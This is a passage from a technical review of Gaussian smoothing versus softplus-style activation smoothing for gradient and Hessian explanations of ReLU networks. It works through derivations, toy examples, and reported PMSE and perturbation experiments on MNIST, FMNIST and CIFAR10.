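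The proof splits the noise into a component along w and components perpendicular to it. Only the component along w changes w·x, by ‖w‖ times its value. Multiplying logistic noise by ‖w‖ gives logistic noise with parameter β/‖w‖, so averaging the ReLU over this scaled noise gives softplus with that parameter. Differentiating both sides with respect to x completes the proof.

The theorem covers a single unit without a bias, though a bias would only shift w·x and wouldn't affect the argument. It also assumes independent logistic noise along a set of axes that includes the direction of w. Adding independent logistic noise to each pixel generally doesn't meet this condition, because a weighted sum of several logistic variables is not logistic. Gaussian noise doesn't have this problem, because its component along any direction is Gaussian. Because the theorem assumes logistic noise, its link to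 SmoothGrad with Gaussian noise relies on the resemblance between the logistic and Gaussian densities.

Dombrowski and colleagues emphasise that the theorem covers only one layer. For deeper networks, they report that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad give visually similar maps, both much less noisy than the plain gradient. Visual similarity is much weaker evidence than a theorem. Torop and colleagues also note that the theory does not extend to networks with several neurons and layers.

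For a network with one hidden layer and isotropic noise, replacing each neuron's ReLU with a Gaussian-smoothed ReLU of width s = σ‖w‖ makes the network exactly equal to h. Softplus with β = 1.81/(σ‖w‖) approximates each neuron's smoothed output to within about 0.017σ‖w‖.

### One β gives many widths

In practice, unit smoothing uses the same β throughout the network. This smooths each unit's input by the same amount, but the width of the smoothing in the network's input space differs between units. For a first-layer neuron with weight vector w, a step of length t along w changes w·x by ‖w‖t, so a width of 1.81/β in w·x corresponds to a width of 1.81/(β‖w‖) in x.

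At β = 10, the width is about 0.18 for a neuron with weight norm 1 and 0.036 for one with norm 5. To match Gaussian input noise with σ = 0.18, the second neuron would need β = 2.

These differences can make f_β depend much more on one side of x than on the other. Take the one-feature network

f(x) = max(0, −x − 0.3) + ⅕ max(0, 5x − 1.5).

The function is zero between −0.3 and 0.3 and rises with slope 1 on both sides, so its two kinks are equally sharp and equally far from x = 0. Under function smoothing with σ = 0.18, each kink contributes 0.55 to the second derivative at 0. Under softplus with β = 10, the left kink contributes 0.45 and the right one only 0.00002, because the right kink's neuron has larger incoming weights. Torop and colleagues describe such effects as asymmetric and measure one with their four-quadrant test.

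The example also shows that f_β depends on how the network represents f. Since ⅕ max(0, 5u) equals max(0, u) for every u, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 5, divide its outgoing weights by 5, and leave the network's outputs unchanged. However, its softplus copy changes, because

⅕ softplus_β(5u) = softplus_(5β)(u).

An extreme case is the function ⅕ max(0, 5x) − max(0, x), which is zero everywhere. Replacing its ReLUs with softplus units with β = 10 gives a function whose second derivative at the origin is 10. Smoothing the function itself gives zero, because h depends only on f.

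A β that suits one network may therefore not suit another. Dombrowski and colleagues used softplus in their attacks and raised β from 10 to 100 during the optimisation for the image classifiers VGG-16, AlexNet and ResNet-18. For DenseNet-121 they used a range of 30 to 300, because at smaller values the softplus maps didn't resemble those of the ReLU network.

### Errors compound with depth

A separate β for each neuron fixes the widths in the first layer. It does not solve the problem in deeper layers, as a small example shows. Let

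f(x) = max(0, |x| − 1), with |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

Two hidden units compute |x|, and a third unit applies the last ReLU. The function is zero between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 or −1 outside that interval.

At x = 0 with σ = 0.3, the noise must exceed 3.33 standard deviations before the output leaves zero. The smoothed value is

h(0) = 2[σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ)] = 2[0.000463 − 0.000429] ≈ 0.00007.

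For softplus, all the weights have size 1, so matching the noise requires β = 1.81/0.3 = 6.05 in each unit. The units that compute |x| each output log(2)/6.05 = 0.115 at x = 0, so their sum is 0.229 instead of zero. The last unit then receives 0.229 − 1 = −0.771 and outputs

log(1 + exp(−6.05 × 0.771))/6.05 ≈ 0.0016.

This is about 23 times h(0). The table compares this point with x = 1, which lies on a kink.

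| Quantity | Function smoothing | Matched softplus units |
|---|---|---|
| Value at x = 0 | 0.00007 | 0.0016 |
| Second derivative at x = 0 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Value at x = 1 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| Second derivative at x = 1 | 1.33 | 1.51 |

At the kink, the two methods agree to within about 14%. Between the kinks, the softplus second derivative is nearly three times too large, though small in absolute terms.

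The main source of the error is the last unit. The units that compute |x| output 0.229, close to the true average of |δ|, 0.239, but the last unit smooths that average again with a symmetric distribution of width 0.3. Across the noisy inputs, |x + δ| has a standard deviation of only 0.18 and is never negative. The smoothing distribution also has heavier tails than a Gaussian, which adds to the error. Replacing softplus with the exact Gaussian curve of width 0.3 in all three units lowers the output to 0.0005, which is still eight times too large.

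Using a Gaussian with the correct mean (0.239) and standard deviation (0.18) for the last unit doesn't solve the problem either. It gives an output of about 0.0000005, more than 100 times too small, because the true distribution of |δ| has a longer right tail. An exact answer requires the whole distribution of each unit's input, including how the inputs depend on one another.

In deeper layers, the matching β also changes from input to input. Near a point x, a deep unit's input uₖ changes at a rate of up to ‖∇uₖ(x)‖, so the matching β is roughly 1.81/(σ‖∇uₖ(x)‖). This gradient changes as earlier units switch on or off.

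Softplus also shifts the activations. At β = 1, a unit whose input is zero outputs 0.69 instead of zero. If 100 such units feed a unit in the next layer, each with a weight of 0.1, they raise its input by 6.9. Weights of mixed sign can cancel part of the shift, but this isn't guaranteed. Dombrowski and colleagues observed that at small β, gradient maps begin to resemble those of other explanation methods, such as Guided Backpropagation. This suggests that strong unit smoothing produces a substantially different map, not just a cleaner version of the original.

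### Swish, GELU and other curves

Swish is u/(1 + exp(−βu)), or u times the slope of softplus. With β = 1 it is also called SiLU. GELU is uΦ(u), the first of the two terms in the formula for a ReLU smoothed with σ = 1.

Swish and GELU are not averages of ReLU over noise. Such an average can't be negative, because ReLU never is, but both curves dip below zero for negative u. Their second derivatives also change sign, at u = ±2.4/β for Swish and u = ±√2 for GELU.

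The change of sign matters when the second derivative is used to measure interaction. For a single neuron with weights (1, 1), function smoothing always gives a positive interaction between the two features. Swish with β = 10 gives an interaction of 5 at the kink, but −0.33 where u = 0.4. The negative value comes from the Swish curve, since the ReLU network's only kink bends upwards. Torop and colleagues report that SmoothHess outperformed Swish-smoothed networks in their additional experiments.

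*H-Sets* also uses an alternative to softplus. Such a curve is an average of ReLU over mean-zero noise when its second derivative is a probability density and the curve approaches ReLU on both sides. The standard deviation of that density is then the smoothing width in the unit's input. The width in the network's input space still depends on the weights, and the errors from depth remain.

### Networks trained with smooth activations

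If a network already has smooth activations, its own Hessian exists and the activations don't need to be replaced. Myana and colleagues describe smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures. Of the image models they evaluate, ViT-Base and DeiT3 use GELU, while EVA-02 and EfficientNet use SiLU. ResNet101 is piecewise linear, and MobileNetV4 mixes ReLU stages with smooth attention blocks. Myana and colleagues extend their theory to models with ReLUs by convolving f with a Gaussian.

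Some researchers choose a smooth activation to measure interactions. As Torop and colleagues recount, Tsang and colleagues applied a Hessian-based method to networks with softplus activations, and Lerman and colleagues replaced ReLU with GELU before training for regression tasks. Janizek and colleagues instead replaced ReLU with softplus after training, when they extended Integrated Gradients to pairs of features. If the activation is replaced before training, the same network makes the predictions and supplies the derivatives, but researchers can't use this approach to explain a ReLU network already in use.

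Networks can be trained with softplus without losing much accuracy. Dombrowski and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with four values of β. Accuracy at β = 5 and β = 10 was comparable to that of the other networks, and it fell slightly when β was below 5. The networks were fairly small and reached at most 88% accuracy, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

Even when the Hessian exists, it may describe the network only in a very small neighbourhood of the input. A GELU neuron with a weight norm of 5 has positive curvature only within √2/5 ≈ 0.28 of its kink-like bend, measured along its weight vector. Function smoothing is still useful for questions about a wider region. It is also easier to justify for a smooth network, because the Hessian of the smoothed function h equals the average of the network's Hessians over the noisy inputs.

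### Averaging or softening the gates

Backpropagation multiplies each derivative that passes through a ReLU by a factor, often called a gate, that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. When noise is added to the network's input, a unit's average gate is the probability that the unit is on. One could compromise between the two kinds of smoothing by averaging the gates over this noise, then running a single backward pass with the averages in place of the zeros and ones.

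Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) introduced a method of this general kind, SmoothDiff, in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. A network's gradient is the product of its layers' Jacobians, which are matrices of first derivatives. SmoothDiff uses automatic differentiation to decompose the expected Jacobian across the network. It saves work by averaging only the non-linear parts, since the Jacobian of a linear layer doesn't depend on the input. Hill and colleagues report that SmoothDiff is more than a hundred times faster than SmoothGrad, which in practice often uses too few samples for a precise average.

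Averaging each factor separately reduces accuracy. The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the factors are uncorrelated, but the gates in a network share the same input noise. For the function max(0, |x| − 1) at x = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, the average slope of |x| is 0.683, and the last unit is on with probability 0.160. Their product is 0.109, but the true slope of the smoothed function is 0.157. The product is too small because large positive noise tends to switch the last unit on and makes the slope of |x| 1. Whether such errors matter in a large network depends on how strongly its gates are correlated.

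*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) introduces Semantic Pullbacks, which soften the on/off decisions with a closed-form formula and so avoid repeated noisy runs. The paper relates this method to SmoothGrad because both rest on the idea that useful directions may be clearer in a local average than in the gradient at one point. It also combines the two approaches. SmoothPullback adds smoothing to the softened gates, and FusionPullback does the same using FusionGrad's method of averaging over noise in the inputs or the network's parameters. Another variant, PullbackAscent, refines the map iteratively and achieved particularly strong results on infidelity, which measures how badly a map predicts the output's response to perturbations.

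A method that runs the original ReLU network forwards and uses softplus slopes only in the backward pass does not always produce the gradient of a smooth function. For the network max(0, max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − 1) at x = (2, 0.5) with β = 1, it gives a vector (V₁, V₂) for which ∂V₁/∂x₂ = 0.131 and ∂V₂/∂x₁ = 0.093. The two derivatives would be equal if (V₁, V₂) were such a gradient. The vector can still highlight relevant features, but its derivatives do not form a symmetric matrix of interactions. Replacing ReLU with softplus throughout avoids this because it changes the forward pass as well.

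### Cost and neighbourhood

Unit smoothing takes much less computation than SmoothGrad to produce a gradient map. It requires one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically uses 10 to 50 samples, according to Dombrowski and colleagues. Unit smoothing also returns the same map every time. The map varies smoothly with x, unlike a SmoothGrad estimate from a fixed set of samples.

The difference in computation is smaller for a full Hessian. Dombrowski and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that computing it exactly takes one backward pass per input feature, or 784 for a 28 × 28 image. SmoothHess with 784 samples needs a similar number of gradient computations, but its result still contains sampling error.

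Unit smoothing keeps its advantage when the user needs only part of the Hessian. For any fixed vector v, backpropagating through v·∇f_β(x) gives the product ∇²f_β(x)v. If v has independent standard normal entries, the average squared length of this product equals the squared Frobenius norm of the Hessian. Dombrowski and colleagues used that identity to penalise curvature during training without forming the whole matrix.

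Unit smoothing also avoids noisy inputs that look nothing like the training data. But the softplus copy passes shifted activations between its layers, and these may also be unlike those that occurred in training. Replacing the ReLUs also leaves kinks in other operations, such as the max pooling in VGG-16, which takes the largest of several neighbouring activations. These operations need their own smooth replacements. Function smoothing smooths every kink at once and needs no changes to the network.

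Both approaches explain a smooth surrogate for the network, and *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups input noise and structural changes together for this reason. The value of h at x is an average of f with known weights, so a user who wants to know how the network behaves within a given distance of x can choose Σ accordingly. However, the value of f_β has no such description, because two networks with identical outputs can have different softplus copies.

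Unit smoothing is therefore reasonable for quick, repeatable gradient maps, or for training, where thousands of samples per input would require too much computation. Function smoothing is better when the user needs a result for a particular neighbourhood, especially for interactions, because the second derivative is most sensitive to the smoothing width. On a small network, a user can check a softplus result against SmoothHess at a few inputs before relying on it elsewhere.

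## Tests on functions whose interactions are known

Nobody knows the true interactions in a network trained on real data, so when SmoothHess and a softplus copy disagree about one, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Torop and colleagues therefore trained networks on two artificial functions of two features, with second derivatives chosen in advance, and measured the Hessian at the origin over a wide range of σ² and β.

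A trained network's interactions can differ from those of the function that produced its data, so knowing that function doesn't fully determine the correct answer for the network. For this reason, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each synthetic experiment twice, once with the true function and once with a trained model. In the first run, any error comes from the explanation method. Torop and colleagues used only trained networks, but one can work out SmoothHess's answers for the true functions by hand.

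### Four Quadrant

The Four Quadrant function is

y(x) = K x₁x₂, with K = 5, 3, 12 and −10 in quadrants 1 to 4.

Within each quadrant, the mixed derivative is K and both single-feature second derivatives are zero. The training data were about 251,000 points, spaced 0.008 apart on a grid covering the square from −2 to 2. A six-layer ReLU network fit them with a mean-squared error of about 0.0001.

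For isotropic noise, the output formula E[Σ⁻¹(δδᵀ − Σ)Σ⁻¹ y(δ)] gives the mixed derivative at the origin as

E[δ₁δ₂ y(δ)]/σ⁴ = E[K δ₁²δ₂²]/σ⁴.

The average of δ₁²δ₂² over the whole cloud is σ⁴, and by symmetry each quadrant supplies a quarter of it. The result is

(5 + 3 + 12 − 10)/4 = 2.5.

The value of σ cancels because y is quadratic along every ray from the origin. Doubling σ multiplies both y(δ) and δδᵀ − Σ by four on average, and the two factors of Σ⁻¹ divide the product by sixteen.

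Torop and colleagues varied σ² from 0.001 to 1. The smoothed mixed derivative stayed close to 2.5 for every σ² above about 0.003. They attribute the deviations at smaller σ² to noise in the network's fit.

The size of the fitting error supports this. If the network's outputs differ from y by a root-mean-square error of η over the cloud, the mixed derivative can be wrong by up to η/σ². Over the whole square, η is about 0.01. If η is similar near the origin, this bound is 0.1 at σ² = 0.1 but 3.2 at σ² = 0.003, which is larger than the mixed derivative itself.

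For the softplus copy, β ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. The mixed derivative passed through 2.5 only briefly, at some β between about 100 and 3,000. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have had no reason to choose that β. Torop and colleagues attribute the failure to smoothing each neuron separately, which doesn't guarantee that points around the origin are weighted symmetrically.

The comparison favours SmoothHess by design, since function smoothing is defined as an average over a symmetric cloud and 2.5 is such an average. SmoothHess should give about 2.5 for any network that fits y closely, whatever its weights. The result therefore confirms that the estimator works and that the network learned the function. The softplus result depends on the weights, so a network trained from a different random start could give a different curve. The experiment used only one network, so it can't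 show how much these curves vary.

### Curvature from the kinks

Torop and colleagues plotted only the mixed derivative. The same formula gives the second derivative of h with respect to x₁ as

E[(δ₁² − σ²) K δ₁δ₂]/σ⁴.

Over positive draws, δ₁(δ₁² − σ²) contributes σ³/√(2π) to the average, and δ₂ contributes σ/√(2π). Each quadrant therefore adds K/(2π) where x₁x₂ is positive and −K/(2π) where it is negative. The total is

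(5 − 3 + 12 + 10)/(2π) = 24/(2π) ≈ 3.8.

The second derivative with respect to x₂ has the same value. Both are larger than the interaction, although the function has no curvature in either feature alone within any quadrant.

This curvature comes from the axes. The function y is zero on both axes and has no jumps, but its slope changes abruptly from one quadrant to the next.

| Border | Slope that changes | Size of the change |
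|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0, x₂ > 0 | with respect to x₁ | 2\|x₂\| |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ < 0 | with respect to x₁ | 22\|x₂\| |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ > 0 | with respect to x₂ | 15\|x₁\| |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ < 0 | with respect to x₂ | 9\|x₁\| |

The changes add up to 24 for each feature. Averaging the slope change in x₁ over the noise in x₂ gives 24σ/√(2π). Multiplying this by the noise density at x₁ = 0, which is 1/(σ√(2π)), gives 24/(2π) again. The mixed derivative has no such contribution, because the slope with respect to x₁ is Kx₂, which is zero at the border x₂ = 0.

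One could reasonably call the 3.8 an error, because changing x₁ alone from the origin leaves y at exactly zero. Someone who reads the entry as the effect of moving x₁ by itself would predict that a step of length t raises y by 1.9t². The entry also depends on the shape of the noise. If the two features have independent noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the second derivative in x₁ becomes 3.8σ₂/σ₁, while the mixed derivative stays at 2.5.

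But the entry describes the cloud correctly. If x₁ is held at u while x₂ varies with the noise, the average output is 5.98σu for positive u and 3.59σ|u| for negative u. This is a V with its point at zero, so the average output bends as x₁ changes. Najafi and colleagues read diagonal Hessian entries as non-linearity in one feature, and y does have a kink in x₁ on every horizontal line except x₂ = 0. The single-feature curvature also accounts for 27% of the output's variance over the cloud, compared with 11% for the interaction, so leaving it out would make the local quadratic model considerably worse.

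Other work on piecewise-linear functions also treats kinks as curvature:

- *Measuring Complexity of Learning Schemes Using Hessian-Schatten Total Variation* (2021) measures a function's complexity through its Hessian. For a continuous piecewise-linear function, this comes down to adding up the slope changes between neighbouring regions, weighted by the size of the border they share.
- *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation* (2019) replaces the missing Hessian with the change in the network's gradient over a small step, divided by the length of the step.
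- Dombrowski and colleagues derive a Hessian for ReLU networks in the sense of distributions, which are generalised functions that can include infinitely narrow spikes. It is well defined inside an integral, and averaging over Gaussian noise is an integral.

For a ReLU network, there is also no way to keep the 2.5 and discard the 3.8. The trained network is piecewise linear and approximates the smooth surface inside each quadrant with many small kinks, so all of its smoothed curvature comes from kinks, including the interaction that the test was designed to find. The 3.8 is therefore correct but easy to misread, especially for a user who expects each diagonal entry to describe one feature with the others held fixed.

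### Nested Interactions

The Nested Interactions test asks whether a method can pick out different interactions at different distances. The target depends on the distance r from the origin:

- for r below 0.6, y = ½x₁² + x₁x₂;
- for r between 0.6 and 1.2, y = x₁x₂;
- beyond 1.2, y = −5x₁x₂.

The interaction between the features is thus 1 within radius 1.2 and −5 outside it. The second derivative in x₁ is 1 within radius 0.6 and 0 elsewhere, and the one in x₂ is 0 everywhere. Torop and colleagues trained another six-layer ReLU network on the same grid of inputs, then varied σ² from 10⁻⁶ to 10 and β from 0.1 to 10,000.

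At σ² = 10⁻⁴, the smoothed Hessian gave about 1 for both the interaction and the curvature in x₁. The curvature in x₁ began to fall towards 0 at about σ² = 0.03, and the interaction began to fall towards −5 at about 0.1. Both continued to fall until σ² reached about 1. Below 10⁻⁴, the results reflected either very local noise or too little smoothing to produce any curvature. The softplus Hessian showed no comparable sequence in the order or size of the three values as β decreased.

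The output formula again gives the expected values for the target itself. Averaged around a circle of radius r, δ₁²δ₂² equals r⁴/8, so the smoothed interaction is

1 − 6exp(−a)(1 + a + a²/2), with a = 0.72/σ².

With b = 0.18/σ², the curvature is 1 − exp(−b)(1 + b + ¾b²) in x₁ and −¼b² exp(−b) in x₂. The last column of the table gives the average interaction over the noisy inputs, which count equally and each contribute either 1 or −5. All values are based on the assumption that the outer rule continues beyond the training square.

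| σ² | Curvature in x₁ | Curvature in x₂ | Smoothed interaction | Average interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.032 | 0.90 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −2.61 | 0.38 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −4.78 | −1.92 |

The expected values begin to fall at about the same noise levels where Torop and colleagues observed falls. However, the smoothed interaction differs from the average interaction in the cloud. At σ² = 0.32, the smoothed value is strongly negative while the average is positive.

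### Why the jumps matter

The difference comes from the jump at radius 1.2. Along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, y drops there from 0.72 to −3.6. Smoothing turns this drop into a steep slope, which adds curvature that is not present in either region. The smoothed interaction changes sign at σ² ≈ 0.16, when only about 1% of the noisy inputs lie beyond the circle. Four Quadrant has no jumps, so its smoothed interaction equals the average of K over the cloud.

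The jumps also make it uncertain what the network learned. A ReLU network is continuous, so it can't reproduce the jumps exactly and must join the regions with steep ramps. This network's mean-squared error was about 0.1, roughly 1,000 times that of the Four Quadrant network. A straight ramp about 0.27 wide around the outer circle would by itself cause an error of this size. On such a ramp, the network's true second derivatives are neither 1 nor −5.

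The overall root-mean-square error, 0.32, is also larger than the target near the origin, since y never exceeds 0.29 inside the smallest circle. If that error were spread evenly over the square, it could hide the inner region completely. The values near 1 at small σ² suggest that the error was concentrated elsewhere, probably around the jumps.

Torop and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions in the data are an imperfect standard for this network. They take the agreement as evidence that the network largely memorised the data and that SmoothHess describes the network correctly. This is reasonable, because the smoothed Hessian depends only on the network's outputs, and a badly fitted network would be unlikely to produce the expected sequence by chance. The agreement also makes poor training an unlikely explanation for the softplus result. Comparing the network's outputs with y in each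 region would test the fit directly.

The results at σ² = 1 are weaker evidence because they depend heavily on how the network extrapolates. Only 9% of the noisy inputs fall outside the training square, but they account for about 45% of the total weight δ₁²δ₂² in the output formula.

### Larger and harder tests

Both experiments measured one network at one point, with two features and isotropic noise. They are good evidence that SmoothHess treats the surroundings of a point symmetrically and responds to the chosen distance. But with two features only one interaction is possible, so neither experiment could show whether the method can identify the right pair among many. A 28 × 28 image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and sampling error affects all of them.

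More recent tests of other interaction methods cover some of these cases. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) uses designs with 10, 30 and 50 features, which give up to 1,225 candidate pairs. Some designs contain no interactions, so any pair a method reports is a false alarm. Another design adds copies of the two interacting features, and a pair that includes a copy counts as wrong. In *SAILS* (2026), the known functions have nine features, three of them irrelevant, and the simulation runs 30 times per setting. *SAILS* also uses the true function as the model, which separates errors in the explanation from errors in training.

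Repeating Four Quadrant with several networks would be a small first step. Moving the input away from the origin would also make the test harder to pass by symmetry alone. At (1, 1) with σ = 0.5, for example, most of the cloud lies in the first quadrant and the expected interaction is 4.63.

The same function could also test correlated noise. For any Gaussian covariance, the smoothed interaction is the average of K over the quadrants, weighted by the share of noisy inputs in each. At the origin, a correlation of 0.5 shifts weight to quadrants 1 and 3 and raises the expected value from 2.5 to 4.5, while a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.5. Torop and colleagues present control over the covariance as an advantage of SmoothHess, and they could use these values to check that control on the network they have already trained.

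## Measurements on trained image and medical networks

Networks trained on real images have no known interactions to check against, so Torop and colleagues judged each method by how well its derivatives predicted the network's output near a test image. They used the derivatives to build a simple local model of the network around the image, then measured how far the model's output was from the network's at nearby inputs.

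### Perturbation mean-squared error

A gradient G and a Hessian H at an input x define the local quadratic model

m(x + v) = f(x) + G·v + ½vᵀHv

for any step v. If a method supplies only a gradient, H is zero and the model is linear. The perturbation mean-squared error, or PMSE, is the average of

[m(x + v) − f(x + v)]²

over the ball of steps with length at most r. In practice, one draws random points from the ball and averages the squared errors.

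Every local model uses f(x) as its value at x, even when its derivatives come from a smoothed function whose value at x is slightly different. Differences in PMSE therefore come only from the derivatives.

A single ReLU shows what each derivative contributes. For f(u) = max(0, u), with an input just to the left of the kink and r = 1, the raw gradient is zero, so the linear model predicts zero everywhere and has a PMSE of 0.167. A slope of ½ halves this to 0.083. Adding a second derivative of 1.25, the best choice here, lowers it to 0.005.

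When inputs have many features, almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface. For a 28 × 28 image, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. PMSE at r = 1 therefore measures the error at a distance of almost exactly 1 and gives very little information about closer inputs.

### Results on three image datasets

Torop and colleagues used balls of radius 0.25, 0.5 and 1 around test images from MNIST, FMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10. For MNIST and FMNIST, they trained five-layer fully connected ReLU networks, which reached test accuracies of about 98% and 88%. For CIFAR10, they trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which reached about 90%.

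The measurements covered two outputs of each network, the score of the predicted class and the activation of one neuron in the second-to-last layer. This was the neuron with the highest average activation on images of a chosen class. The chosen classes were the digit three, dresses and cats.

The table compares the methods at radius 1. Each entry is a method's PMSE divided by the PMSE of SmoothGrad and SmoothHess used together, so an entry of 2 means twice the error.

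| Network output | Softplus gradient and Hessian | SmoothGrad alone | Softplus gradient alone | Raw gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST class score | 1.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 1,000 |
| MNIST neuron | 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8,800 |
| FMNIST class score | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1,400 |
| FMNIST neuron | 1.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1,100 |
| CIFAR10 class score | 2.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 42 |
| CIFAR10 neuron | 4.4 | 5.2 | 10 | 88 |

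For the CIFAR10 class score, the PMSE was 0.12 for SmoothGrad with SmoothHess, 0.25 for the softplus pair, 0.49 for SmoothGrad alone and 5.0 for the raw gradient. Taking square roots gives typical errors in the score of about 0.35, 0.5, 0.7 and 2.2.

SmoothGrad with SmoothHess had the lowest average error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and radius. The softplus pair's errors were 10% to 25% higher on MNIST and between 4 and 14 times as high on the CIFAR10 neuron.

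Adding SmoothHess to SmoothGrad always reduced the error by at least 70%. This is good evidence that the networks' outputs curve appreciably over these distances and that the smoothed Hessian captures much of the curvature.

SmoothGrad and the softplus gradient had nearly equal PMSE in every case except the CIFAR10 neuron. Torop and colleagues suggest that the symmetry of Gaussian smoothing may matter more for second derivatives, but they call for more investigation. Both linear models also omit the curvature, which causes most of their error, so small differences between their slopes hardly affect the PMSE.

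The advantage over softplus also appeared in a larger network. Torop and colleagues repeated the class-score measurement with ResNet-101, again trained on CIFAR10. At radius 1, the PMSE was 0.0069 for SmoothGrad with SmoothHess, 0.017 for the softplus pair and 0.033 for SmoothGrad alone. The order was the same at the two smaller radii.

They also tried replacing the ReLUs with Swish, and the results show how much a poor Hessian can reduce accuracy. For the ResNet-18 class score at radius 1, the Swish gradient alone had a PMSE of 0.60. Adding the Swish Hessian raised the PMSE to 7.9, which is worse than the raw gradient's.

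### An oddity in the raw-gradient results

The raw gradient's errors are so large that they deserve a check. If a linear model's slope differs from the best slope by a vector e, this adds

‖e‖²r²/(d + 2)

to its PMSE. On the MNIST class score, the raw gradient had a PMSE of 0.0042, 0.017 and 0.067 at the three radii. All three values imply an e of length about 7.3.

This is surprising because a ReLU network is exactly linear close to x. As the ball shrinks towards that linear region, the raw gradient should become more accurate and the implied slope error should fall. The slope error could stay constant if the linear regions were much smaller than 0.25 and the gradient varied rapidly between them. But SmoothGrad's error at radius 0.25 was about 900 times smaller, so the network was very nearly linear over the whole ball. The raw gradient would have to fluctuate on an extremely fine scale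 to be so far off at typical test images.

Another possibility is a mistake in the calculation, such as a gradient with the wrong scale. The published figures aren't enough to tell. The comparison between SmoothHess and softplus doesn't depend on the raw gradient, but the raw gradient's thousandfold errors are weak evidence for smoothing until someone reproduces them.

### How much the 18 wins show

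The averages come from 200 test images each for MNIST and FMNIST and 100 for CIFAR10, and PMSE varied widely across images. For the CIFAR10 class score at radius 1, the mean was 0.12 for SmoothGrad with SmoothHess (standard deviation 0.43) and 0.25 for the softplus pair (standard deviation 0.64). Since PMSE can't be negative, standard deviations this large mean that a few images with very high errors raised the averages substantially.

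If these are standard deviations across test images, as seems likely, the standard errors of the two means are about 0.04 and 0.06, and the gap of 0.13 is less than two standard errors of the difference. Comparing the methods image by image would be more sensitive, because both used the same images, but Torop and colleagues report only averages and standard deviations.

SmoothHess did best in all 18 combinations, which is more convincing than any single gap, though the results come from only three networks and share many of the same images. It was also more consistent from image to image, with the lowest standard deviation in 15 combinations and a tie for lowest in two.

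PMSE favours averaging methods. SmoothGrad and SmoothHess give the best quadratic fit to f over the Gaussian cloud, and with σ close to r/√d the cloud covers nearly the same inputs as the ball, so they come close to minimising PMSE by design. Softplus derivatives do not have this property for any β. The size of the gap between the methods is still useful to know, and PMSE is a sensible measure for someone who wants to predict the network's output at a given distance.

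PMSE is less informative about individual interactions. It tests the whole Hessian at once, and errors in a few entries barely change the total, so a low PMSE doesn't guarantee that the pair with the largest entry interacts most.

Torop and colleagues tried 113 values of β in softplus for MNIST and FMNIST and 132 for CIFAR10, but only three values of σ for each radius. A badly chosen β is therefore unlikely to explain the poorer softplus results, although a separate β for each layer might have done better.

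β is also hard to choose without a search, because a value that works for one network can be far off for another. For the class score, as the radius r rose from 0.25 to 1, the best β for the softplus pair fell from 400 to 200 to 95 on MNIST and from 11.5 to 6 to 3.5 on CIFAR10. Torop and colleagues describe the best β as roughly proportional to the radius, but in these results it is roughly inversely proportional. The product of β and r is about 100 for the MNIST network and about 3 for ResNet-18, so β has to be adjusted for each network, while the rule for σ needed no such adjustment.

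### Perturbations that change the prediction

The second test used the local models to attack the classifiers. For each test image, Torop and colleagues looked for the step of limited length that would most lower the probability of the predicted class. They then applied the step to the image and checked whether the original network's prediction changed.

A linear model gives the answer directly, since the best step goes straight against the gradient. With a quadratic model, one has to minimise

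G·v + ½vᵀHv, subject to ‖v‖ ≤ r.

This problem can have several local minima because H may have both positive and negative eigenvalues, but a standard reformulation finds the global minimum. To keep the computation manageable, Torop and colleagues used only the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, up to 98% of the total eigenvalue size for MNIST and FMNIST and 80% for CIFAR10.

The table gives the percentage of predictions that stayed the same, so lower values mean more effective attacks. The bottom row is for steps in random directions.

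| Local model | MNIST, 0.25 | MNIST, 0.75 | FMNIST, 0.5 | CIFAR10, 0.4 | CIFAR10, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad and SmoothHess | 93.0 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 15.0 | 4.5 |
| SmoothGrad alone | 93.3 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Softplus gradient and Hessian | 93.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Softplus gradient alone | 93.3 | 53.8 | 51.5 | 29.5 | 8.5 |
| Raw gradient | 93.3 | 56.0 | 52.3 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
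| Random direction | 99.8 | 99.0 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 |

SmoothGrad with SmoothHess was the most effective in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and step length. It tied with the softplus pair at the smallest MNIST step, and with SmoothGrad alone at the smallest and largest FMNIST steps. At the largest CIFAR10 step, SmoothGrad alone changed every prediction, while adding SmoothHess left 4.5% unchanged.

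Torop and colleagues suggest that adding second-order terms makes the model worse because the CIFAR10 network behaves in such a complex way over this distance. The eigenvector shortcut may also have contributed, because it restricts the step to the directions it keeps and discards any part of the gradient outside them. With a threshold of 80%, this loss could be considerable.

Most of the improvement over the raw gradient came from smoothing the gradient. At a step length of 0.4 on CIFAR10, SmoothGrad cut the share of surviving predictions from 34% to 17%, and SmoothHess cut it to 15%, a further reduction of four of the 200 test images. Across all its wins, SmoothHess beat SmoothGrad by at most 3.5 percentage points, or seven images. The test therefore supports Gaussian smoothing over softplus more clearly than it supports using interactions.

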